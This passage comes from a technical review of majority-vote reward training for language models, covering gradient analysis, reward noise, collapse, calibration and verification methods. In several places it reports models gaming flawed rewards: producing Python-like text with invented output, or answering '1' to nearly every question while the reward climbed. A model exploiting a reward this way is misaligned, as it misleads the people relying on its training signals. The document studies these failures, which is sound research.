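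The first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions with a wrong majority and at least one correct sample. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the vote update would still raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. They also measured how much each question's own label and the other questions contributed to the cosine between the batch update and that question's gold gradient. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.) The question's own wrong label contributed 0.007 on average, and the other questions contributed 0.075, compared with 0.074 if gold labels had been used.

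### Shrinkage and misdirection

When the majority answer is correct, the vote and the gold reward give every sample the same reward. The two batch updates therefore differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the vote update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp, \qquad R_\perp = \frac{\|E_\perp\|}{\|G_{\text{gold}}\|}$$

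*Shrinkage*, $\beta$, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. *Misdirection*, $R_\perp$, is the relative size of the part of the vote's update that is perpendicular to the gold update. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, and only misdirection changes the update's direction.

Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how the errors add up. A hundred errors of length 1 in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, while a hundred errors in the same direction have a sum of length 100. For a batch of $B$ questions, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have a wrong majority, this gives

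$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $s_e$ is the typical length of one question's perpendicular error, and $s_g$ is the typical length of its gold gradient. The *coherence* $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors of two questions, and $\rho_g$ is the same average for gold gradients. As the batch grows, misdirection approaches zero if $\rho_e$ is zero, but levels off at $\varepsilon (s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$ if $\rho_e$ is positive.

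For example, suppose errors and gold gradients have the same length and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. Shared errors also have a coherence of 0.02, and independent errors have none. The table gives the misdirection.

| Questions per batch | Half the majorities wrong, independent errors | Half wrong, shared errors | A tenth wrong, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
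| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

In the largest batch, independent errors on half the questions do less harm than shared errors on a tenth of them.

Random flips of gold rewards are the simplest case of independent error. If each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward of 1 becomes $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a reward of 0 becomes $\varepsilon$. The difference between them falls from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$, and subtracting the group mean removes the constant offset $\varepsilon$. The expected update is therefore $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{gold}}$. With 30% of rewards flipped, it points in the same direction as $G_{\text{gold}}$ and is 40% as long.

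### Comparing vote updates with gold updates

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues computed the gradient of each sample's log probability and compressed it into a *gradient sketch* of 65,536 numbers. The update under any reward is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could compare many rewards on the same samples. Cosines computed from the sketches were within 0.004 of the exact values.

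Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore divided the questions at random into two halves and measured three cosines between the halves: vote against gold ($X$), gold against gold ($Y$) and vote against vote ($Z$). The noise from the choice of questions cancels in the ratio

$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

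which estimates the cosine between the two updates for an unlimited batch. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.

| Model before training | Gold against gold | Vote against gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
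| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

All five intervals include 1. The result is precise for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the Llama intervals are also consistent with an angle of about 20 degrees between the two updates.

The vote's errors on different questions were almost unrelated. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on two questions with a wrong majority had an average cosine of 0.0002, no higher than for random rewards. The gold gradients of two questions with a correct majority had an average cosine of 0.022. Even an alignment this small adds up over a batch. In the three models tested, the shared part of the gold gradients outweighed the question-specific part once a batch had more than about 40 to 70 questions.

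The main comparison leaves out groups in which all samples have the same gold reward, because they give no gold update. On Qwen3-4B-Base this removes 92 of 256 groups, including every group without a correct sample, where the vote must be wrong. With these groups included, the corrected cosine was 0.985 (0.940 to 1.073), but misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote update also grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. These figures imply that the part of the vote update along the gold update grew from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the gold update's length, so votes among exclusively wrong answers still pushed the model in the gold direction.

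Part of this common direction may just train the model to finish with a readable answer. At the first training step, a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's samples had no readable answer, and both rewards give such samples zero. Wilson and colleagues did not measure how much of the match this explains.

### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Next, they corrupted the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by flipping them at random or by marking the longest correct samples as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The table also includes several rewards that need no labels.

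| Reward | Samples whose reward differs from gold | Noise-corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Length rule | 10% | 0.77 |
| Length rule | 20% | 0.29 |
| Length rule | 31% | −0.13 |
| Hard majority reward | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23% | 0.975 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen sample | 19% | 0.961 |
| Separately trained reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
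| Response length | not applicable | −0.42 |

At the same 20% error rate, random flips left the gradient direction intact, while the length rule nearly destroyed it. The contrast appeared on all five models.

Full training runs show a similar pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker designed to make errors. Moderate random errors mainly delayed learning. When the checker accepted every response containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy leveled off below what training without checker errors achieved. The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

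Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and likewise concluded that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. In one exception they include, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% random flips, although the formula predicts only a smaller update. Independent errors are thus safer than shared ones, but they may still cause a particular model to collapse.

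### Rewards that favour frequent answers on every question

The random-sample reward in the table is relevant to graded votes because in expectation it equals the frequency reward. It picks one sample from the group and gives 1 to every sample with the same answer, so an answer with seven of sixteen votes earns 7/16 on average. Its corrected cosine with the gold update is 0.961 (interval 0.942 to 0.989), which is an angle of about 16 degrees.

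Unlike the hard majority reward, the frequency reward differs from the gold reward even when the majority is right, because it also rewards common wrong answers. If the program only subtracts the mean, as in these measurements, it also gives more weight to questions where the most common answer has a wide lead. These deviations recur from question to question, so they don't cancel. Their coherence was 0.0063, compared with 0.0003 for the hard majority reward's errors and 0.0079 for the gold gradients.

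This is evidence against the idea that a softer vote is generally closer to full supervision. It agrees with the training comparisons by Tan, Yuan and colleagues, in which the frequency reward did worse. Still, the measurement comes from one untrained model, and 16 degrees is a modest deviation. Nobody has measured the softmax vote reward at sharper settings, but its deviation should shrink as the sharpening exponent grows, since the reward then approaches the hard vote.

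One training result points slightly the other way. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards within a method that blocks updates to the tokens of the final answer. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the frequency reward scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the hard majority reward on each of three models. Differences this small could easily be noise.

### Training on wrong majority answers

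In the most extreme test, He and colleagues trained a model almost entirely on wrong votes. They selected 32 DAPO questions on which the untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave a wrong majority answer with more than 40% of the votes. One or two of the 32 training votes were occasionally right in the first steps, but none were after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

They found a similar effect with a confidence reward. They trained six models, each on a single problem where the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, and each came to solve two problems it had not trained on. But answers to the same two problems had also changed from wrong to right in He and colleagues' earlier single-problem runs, so these problems may be unusually easy to correct.

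Neither experiment included a control model rewarded just for giving a readable answer. Zhu and Kang (2026) included one in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labelled with its own wrong answers, after removing the 16% of labels that were correct. The trained model beat the untrained one on single answers, but did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. It scored 8.5 to 10 points below a model trained on correct labels, and its pass@k for larger $k$ fell below the untrained model's. Training on wrong answers can therefore raise accuracy, but much of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format.

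Mixing correct and wrong labels does less damage. Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Qwen models also got worse from 50% on graph problems. Zhu and Kang found that performance fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

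These losses are consistent with the formula for misdirection, which doesn't limit shrinkage. When only some labels are wrong, the correct ones still supply part of the gold update. When every label is wrong, training can push the model in a useful direction only through what the wrong answers have in common with the right ones.

### From one update to a whole run

Vote and gold updates match when compared as single steps from the same model, but small differences can add up over many steps. In the training runs of Wilson and colleagues, the run with the gold reward ended with higher majority-vote accuracy. Doubling the vote run's batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap at step 10 (54.5% against 58.2%), so noise within single batches is an unlikely cause.

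After 20 steps, the vote update still had 98% of the gold component and pointed 14 degrees away from the gold update on the same batch. At step 10, however, misdirection was 0.62, and the samples were too noisy to calculate a corrected cosine. Wilson and colleagues saw the same disturbance in a second run and could not explain it.

They also checked whether errors from different steps share a direction. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the errors of two steps was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than a random walk, roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59. The same errors with random signs gave an exponent of 0.54. Nine steps are too few to predict a long run. The run used less than one pass over 29,000 problems, so it did not test what happens when questions repeat.

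The single-question models become relevant when training repeats questions. In a batch of one, the question's own gradient is the entire update, and the model becomes more certain of its leading answer until it settles on that answer. In a large batch of new questions, each wrong vote contributes to only one update, and the other questions largely determine the outcome. When a small set of questions returns many times, training rewards the same wrong answer on every pass, and even a small influence can build up. In the 32-question experiment, the model became certain of wrong answers to the training questions while it improved on others.

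Long runs on large question sets usually collapse even while the questions are new, so errors that started out unrelated must at some point come to share a direction. Ye and colleagues recorded such a case with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH. Late in training, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, so the wrong votes favoured the same token and reinforced each other. Only about 2.4% of the correct answers were 1, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose almost to its maximum.

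Blocking updates to the final answer's tokens prevented this collapse over ten passes. Training was also stable when those tokens received a quarter of the normal update, but it declined slowly at half and collapsed rapidly at three quarters. The common error therefore seems to be mainly in the last few tokens of a response. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives more direct evidence that wrong votes cause the decline, since training stayed stable when the researchers used correct answers to remove the wrong majority labels.

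Keeping the votes of the untrained model avoids this feedback but gives a weaker push in the right direction early in training. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the vote run's samples with the untrained model's majority answers. These were correct on 33% of questions and delivered 63% of the gold component, compared with 35% and 98% for current votes. Shafayat and colleagues found fixed votes more stable, and these votes do not change if training leads the model into a shared mistake.

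## Tracking answers during training: lost correct answers and false confidence

Average accuracy can rise during vote training even as the model starts to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Researchers can see these losses only if they track how many of the sampled answers to each question are correct as training proceeds.

### The extinction window

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through TTRL runs with three models on four mathematics benchmarks. On many questions, the correct answer had a chance of winning the majority vote early in training, but then shrank to a minority of the samples and almost disappeared. They call that early period the Correct-Answer Extinction Window.

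The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among the questions the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer was the majority answer in about 58% of groups at the start of training and in almost none in the final third.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues detect the window without labels, using the *flip rate*, the share of a question's last five votes in which the majority answer changed. The flip rate is high while the majority shifts between answers and falls once one answer dominates. In the Llama run, 41.1% of samples were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after it had fallen. Test accuracy dropped visibly only after the flip rate fell, so the flip rate gives some advance warning. But it also falls when a question settles on the correct answer, so a fall doesn't show whether the majority answer is correct.

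### One question over ten updates

In this made-up example, a model gives the correct answer to a question 38% of the time, one particular wrong answer 36%, and various other answers 26%. Each update draws 16 samples and multiplies the odds of the most common answer among them by 1.5. The probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion.

| Update | Votes for correct, wrong, other | Flip rate | Correct answer afterwards | Wrong answer afterwards |
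|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 38% | 36% |
| 1 | 5, 7, 4 | 0 | 32% | 46% |
| 2 | 7, 6, 3 | 0.2 | 42% | 39% |
| 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.4 | 35% | 49% |
| 4 | 5, 9, 2 | 0.4 | 28% | 59% |
| 5 | 4, 10, 2 | 0.4 | 21% | 69% |
| 6 | 3, 11, 2 | 0.4 | 16% | 77% |
| 8 | 2, 13, 1 | 0 | 8% | 88% |
| 10 | 1, 15, 0 | 0 | 4% | 94% |

The lead switches twice between the correct answer and the wrong one, and then the wrong answer keeps winning. Each win lowers the probability of the correct answer. *SIMIT* (2026) derives the same effect for exact optimisation, where a wrong majority pushes the correct answer below its initial probability. After update 10, a group of 16 samples contains no correct answer about half the time. After the wrong answer wins five more times, this happens 92% of the time, so even a perfect judge would usually have no correct answer to choose.

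A single sample decided the outcome. If one of the seven wrong samples at update 3 had been correct, the correct answer would have won that vote 7 to 6 and risen to 52%. The lock-in formula describes this early race between close answers. The example leaves out updates on other questions, which can have a larger effect than the question's own vote.

### How often correct answers disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues call a question *degraded* if at least half of its samples were correct early in training and this share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They call it *learned* if the share rose from below 15% to at least 50%. Degraded questions were far more common than learned ones for the two weaker models on MATH-500:

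| Model | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-4B lost few correct answers because it already answered about three quarters of the questions reliably. Very hard benchmarks also had few degraded questions, because there were few correct answers to lose.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues argue that average accuracy conceals this damage, but their Llama figures are inconsistent. Accuracy on the degraded questions fell by 63 points on average. Even if every other question had ended at the top of its category's range, final accuracy could not have exceeded about 45%. But they report a rise from 43.9% before training to 52.1%. The two results probably come from different checkpoints or different ways of sampling. If so, the damage would have been visible in the average by the end of the run.

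The cause of these losses is also less certain than the window's name suggests. By definition, the correct answer to a degraded question starts with at least half of the samples, so a vote on that question alone should usually strengthen it. Training on other questions probably contributed to the losses. Lin, Kuai and colleagues also used a sampling temperature of 0.6 and a mini-batch size of 1, both of which made training less stable in He and colleagues' tests. The rates may therefore be lower under more stable settings.

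### An attempt to keep the window open

Their intervention, TTRL-Guard, uses only vote shares and flip rates. It has three parts:

1. It shrinks a question's update as its flip rate rises, by up to half, with further reductions in some cases.
2. While the flip rate is above 0.3, it also rewards minority answers that have at least a quarter of the votes.
3. If a question was once contested and its majority answer has since averaged more than half of the votes, it skips the update with probability 0.7. It skips at most a quarter of the questions in a step.

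They describe the first part as scaling the reward, but GRPO would cancel that scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. The first part has an effect here because their final objective uses it to scale the question's whole loss instead.

With the votes in the invented example, TTRL-Guard would reward the correct answer at updates 3 to 5 and usually skip the question from update 6. Skipping helps the model keep producing some correct samples but does not make the correct answer the most common one again. The method would treat the question the same way if the two answers were swapped.

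The next table gives the share of questions that declined, including those with smaller declines that started from a lower level.

| Model and benchmark | Declined, TTRL | Declined, TTRL-Guard | Learned, TTRL | Learned, TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 60.2% | 28.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AMC | 15.6% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 15.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
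| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The headline gain of 54% on AIME 2025 is relative, and represents a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or two to three more problems out of 30. Average accuracy over the four benchmarks rose by less, from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. SCOPE, a competing method that weights votes by the model's confidence, did slightly better on Llama (29.6%).

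The method helps mainly by reducing the loss of correct answers, since hardly any new questions become solvable. Lin, Kuai and colleagues regard the timing of the improvement as causal evidence that controlling flips produces it. However, they did not test a lower learning rate as a control, even though two of the method's three parts also make the model learn more slowly from contested questions.

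### Collapse that average token entropy misses

Many training programs report *token entropy*, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. A collapse can happen without a sharp fall in this measure, even though such a fall seems a natural warning sign. *Steepest Paths First* (Lin, Fang and Yan, 2026) describes a run in which the answers narrowed while token entropy barely changed.

The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, on MATH problems. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each problem from the model and kept the most frequent one as a fixed label. These labels were correct for 62.7% of the training problems. They then tested the model on 512 other problems and compared it with one trained on correct answers.

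| Measure | Untrained | Votes, step 40 | Votes, step 100 | Correct answers, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 42.8% | 62.8% | 59.7% | 75.3% |
| Change in pass@32, in points | | +4.3 | −4.9 | +7.4 |
| Samples repeating the untrained model's wrong majority answer | 22% | 24% | 36% | 13% |
| Answer entropy | not reported | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Token entropy | 0.344 | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.278 |

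The third row covers the 82 test problems that the untrained model failed in all 32 attempts. By step 100, the vote-trained model gave its old wrong answer to these problems much more often. It beat the untrained model on single samples by 16.9 points, so it would look like a success if judged by single-sample accuracy alone. But given 32 attempts, it failed 34 problems that the untrained model could solve and solved only nine that the untrained model could not. Token entropy was only 0.015 below its starting value and had risen slightly since step 40.

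A mathematical solution contains many tokens that have little to do with which answer the model reaches. Most complete a word, copy a number or continue a routine sentence. A few decide the answer, for example whether to add or subtract. The entropy of whole responses splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{response} \mid \text{answer})$$

The second part is the variety among responses that reach the same answer, and it is usually far larger. For example, a 1,400-token response with an average token entropy of 0.34 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) has a total of 476 nats. If the model chooses equally among four answers, its answer entropy is only $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. If it then collapses to one answer and nothing else changes, the average entropy per token falls by about 0.001 nats. A slight increase in the variety of wording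 would hide that drop.

Token entropy can rise while the entropy over solution strategies falls. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a case in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while strategy entropy drops from 2.77 to 2.14, because the surviving strategy can be worded in many ways.

Measuring answer entropy directly still doesn't show whether a model has lost correct answers. In the table, both entropies are lowest for the model trained on correct answers, which is also the most accurate and has the highest pass@32. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the general point that the same fall in entropy can come from removing errors or from losing correct ways to solve a problem.

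The vote run used one small model and one random seed. Lin, Fang and Yan also measured token entropy on a fixed set of responses, which could miss changes in the text the trained model writes. But the dilution arithmetic applies to any model that writes long responses.

### Vote share as a measure of confidence

A confidence measure is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To compute it, they group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

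Without vote training, vote share is often a useful confidence measure because the model's samples tend to disagree on questions that are hard for it. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) counts this built-in calibration among the main advantages of voting. Vote training rewards the model for removing that disagreement, whether or not the agreed answer is correct.

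Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, the majority answer has 90% of the votes and is correct 45 times. On the other 50, it has 50% of the votes and is correct 25 times. Vote share is therefore perfectly calibrated. Now suppose training makes every vote unanimous without changing any majority answer. The majority is still correct on 70 questions, but its vote share is 100% on all of them, so the calibration error rises from zero to 30 points. Vote share also no longer separates the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. Single-sample accuracy, however, rises from at most 66% to 70%, so the run looks like an improvement.

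A softer vote temperature can only slow this process. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by using agreement to train a confidence estimate instead of rewarding the answers.

Direct measurements of calibration before and after majority-vote training are hard to find, but two results come close. In free-form training without an exploration bonus, Hwang and Hwang found that 75.7% of eligible problems ended with at least 95% agreement, but the majority answer was correct on only 45.3% of problems. If both figures cover the same problems, at least 30% of them ended with a nearly unanimous wrong answer. This estimate is rough, and the problem set was deliberately difficult.

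The other result is that the gap between vote reward and accuracy grew during the run by Wilson and colleagues. When the majority answer to a question is correct, the average vote reward equals the share of correct samples, so the whole gap comes from questions with a wrong majority. It grew because the difference between the share of samples agreeing on wrong answers and the share giving correct ones widened.

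*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that overconfidence also develops when the reward is based on correct answers rather than votes, and attributes it to a reward that counts only whether a response is correct. Such a reward gives the model no incentive to remain uncertain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. The score is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct, and computing it requires labels. Accuracy and calibration both improved, although calibration error often stayed high on unfamiliar subjects.

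### Why confidence training improved calibration in RLSF

One label-free method appears to contradict this account. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, rewarded confidence and reported better calibration. Their method, RLSF, works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model writes ten responses to each question, each starting with a different likely first token.
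2. A program scores each response by the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position in the final answer.
3. A separate reward model learns to prefer the responses with higher scores.
4. PPO trains the language model on the reward model's scores. In a second version, DPO (direct preference optimization) trains it on the ranked responses, without a reward model.

The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, for a single greedy response per question.

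| Model and task | Accuracy, before → PPO | Error before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0 → 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 → 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 → 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 → 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 → 98.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
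| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 → 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |

PPO clearly improved calibration on the two multiple-choice tasks (the first two rows), but its results on arithmetic were mixed. DPO made calibration worse in five of the six cases. Van Niekerk and colleagues' claim that RLSF improved calibration on every task is therefore too strong.

The largest improvement in calibration, Gemma 2's on ARC Easy, would be expected from training that raises confidence. Gemma 2 was wrong on only 3% of the questions, so overconfidence can explain at most 3 of its 16 points of calibration error. The rest must be underconfidence, which more confidence reduces. For Phi-2, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. If Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, the higher accuracy alone could account for its lower calibration error.

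RLSF also lacks TTRL's feedback loop. The frozen model ranks the responses once, so the rankings don't change as the trained model becomes more confident. The reward model learns from whole responses, including their reasoning, and may pick up features of good solutions that carry over to other questions. Van Niekerk and colleagues also measured token probabilities in the answer, not agreement among samples. Their results show that training on confidence doesn't have to harm calibration, but they don't show that vote share stays reliable when it is the reward.

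### Warning signs during a run

Several quantities can reveal a problem without labels. Each detects a change in the model's behaviour, which a person then has to interpret.

| Quantity | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Average vote share | A sudden jump | It also rises in successful training |
| Flip rate | A fall after a contested period | The correct answer may have won |
| Answers across questions | The same answer to many unrelated questions | It appears only in severe collapse |
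| Response length | A sharp change | Successful training can also change length |
| Token entropy | A sharp fall | It can miss answer collapse |

Repeated answers across questions are the strongest of these signs. If a model answers "1" to nearly every problem in a varied set, most of those answers must be wrong, which is clear even without labels. Response length is a less specific sign. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, with a reward for low token entropy and 12 or 8 samples per question, programming accuracy fell from peaks of 15.4% and 14.9% to 12.9% and 13.1% as responses became much shorter. With 16 samples, responses became longer during the collapse.

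Labels are needed to measure accuracy, pass@k, calibration error and the share of rewarded samples that are wrong. The last is more informative than overall reward accuracy, which stays high because it counts unrewarded wrong answers as correct reward decisions. In a TTRL run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, *TRUER* (2026) found that reward accuracy went from 94.67% at the start to 94.21% at the end. Most of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers.

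A small labelled check set is enough to detect a severe collapse. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a 20-point fall would be obvious but a slow decline would be hard to see. Testing the same questions at every checkpoint makes smaller changes easier to detect. Some of the labelled questions should come from the training set, because new questions alone would not show whether the model has lost correct answers to the questions it is being trained on.

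## Experiments that check the vote against outside evidence

A labelled check set can show that a model has settled on wrong answers, but it doesn't change the reward. Several groups have changed the reward by adding information that the votes lack. They run code, search for formal proofs, train a judge on labelled examples, or have the model check its own answers. Most of these methods keep the vote and use the check to correct it.

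### Checking answers by running code

In March 2026, Liao and colleagues added a code check to TTRL and called the result T³RL. It treats each sample as follows:

1. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and the sample's reasoning and writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program.
3. If the output matches the sample's answer, the sample counts as verified and gets $\omega$ votes. Any other sample gets one vote.
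4. Samples that give the winning answer of this weighted vote earn 1, and all others earn 0.

The reward is still a hard majority reward, but with a corrected count. The best results came with $\omega = 5$. The table shows these results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The verifier was a coding model of the same size.

| Benchmark | Majorities changed by the check | Accuracy, TTRL | Accuracy, T³RL |
|---|---|---|---|
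| MATH-500 | 12.87% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| AMC | 10.75% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.40% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by one to four points. It also did better on benchmarks the model had not trained on, by about three points on average.

The check changed the fewest majorities on AIME, where the gain was largest, so the number of changed majorities does not explain the size of the gains. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from the same experiments showing that 25.85% of majorities were wrong on MATH-500 and 73.33% on AIME. Even if every change on AIME was a correction, the check fixed only about 7% of the wrong majorities there. The five-point gain on AIME equals one and a half problems, so it may be partly luck.

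MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, which allows a finer comparison:

| Level | 1 (easiest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |
| T³RL | 95.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain rises with each difficulty level, from 0.2% to 4.3%. The absolute gain is close to zero on the two easiest levels and about two percentage points on each of the others.

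### Why an unreliable check can still help

Only 25% of the samples that passed the check for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were correct, but the check was useful because correct samples passed more often than wrong ones. The reported precision (25%), recall (51.5%) and accuracy (73.2%) imply that about 52% of correct samples passed, against 24% of wrong ones. With $\omega = 5$, a correct sample therefore gets 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one 1.9. If all wrong answers pass equally often, the correct answer can win with 63% as many samples as the leading wrong answer.

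In training, counting *only* verified samples did worse than the weighted vote, although by the same calculation it should do better, since the correct answer would then need just 46% as many samples. One likely reason is that only about 17 of 64 samples are left to count. Another is that the verifier can make the same coding mistake on every sample with the correct answer, which removes that answer entirely. The choice of weight matters much less, with $\omega = 2$ coming within 0.4 points of $\omega = 5$.

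Running the code accounted for about half of the gain on AIME. A verifier that judged samples without running code reached 18.3%. The choice of verifier also mattered for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When it wrote its own checking programs, it scored 16.7%, less than one point above TTRL. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of their gains when they wrote their own.

A very weak verifier lowers accuracy. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters in both roles, average accuracy fell from 15.7% under TTRL to 14.3%. Many of the verifier's programs just printed the sample's answer, so the check always passed, and others did not run.

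The largest gain came on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles, which suit exact checking. In these puzzles, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints, and a solver tested them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with this check, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

### Voting on which answer to prove

Checking every sample takes a lot of computation, so *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks only the majority answer. Its program translates the question and this answer into a statement for Lean, a proof checker, and searches for a proof. If it finds one, samples with the majority answer receive a reward of 1 and all others receive 0.

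A search can fail even when the answer is correct, so the method needs a second rule for answers it cannot confirm. The simplest rule is to give no reward and skip the question. Chen and colleagues instead make the majority answer slightly less likely and reward each of the other answers according to its share of the remaining votes. If the leading answer fails in the group with 7, 4, 3 and 2 votes, the standardised advantages are −0.08, 1.38, −0.32 and −2.01, so the runner-up receives nearly all of the support. This helps if the runner-up is correct, but the pipeline fails to confirm about 12% of correct answers, and in those cases the update promotes a wrong one.

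They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard majority reward, no proof | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof, otherwise reward the majority | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Proof, otherwise reward the other answers | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
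| Gold reward | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

The full method matched the gold reward within half a point. However, the first two rows should be equal, because rewarding the majority answer whether its proof succeeds or fails is the same as the plain hard majority reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the second row to the harm of rewarding unproved majorities, but the first row rewards them too. The gap of up to seven points must come from variation between runs or an undescribed difference in set-up, so gains of two or three points in the other rows are uncertain.

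### A judge that reads the image

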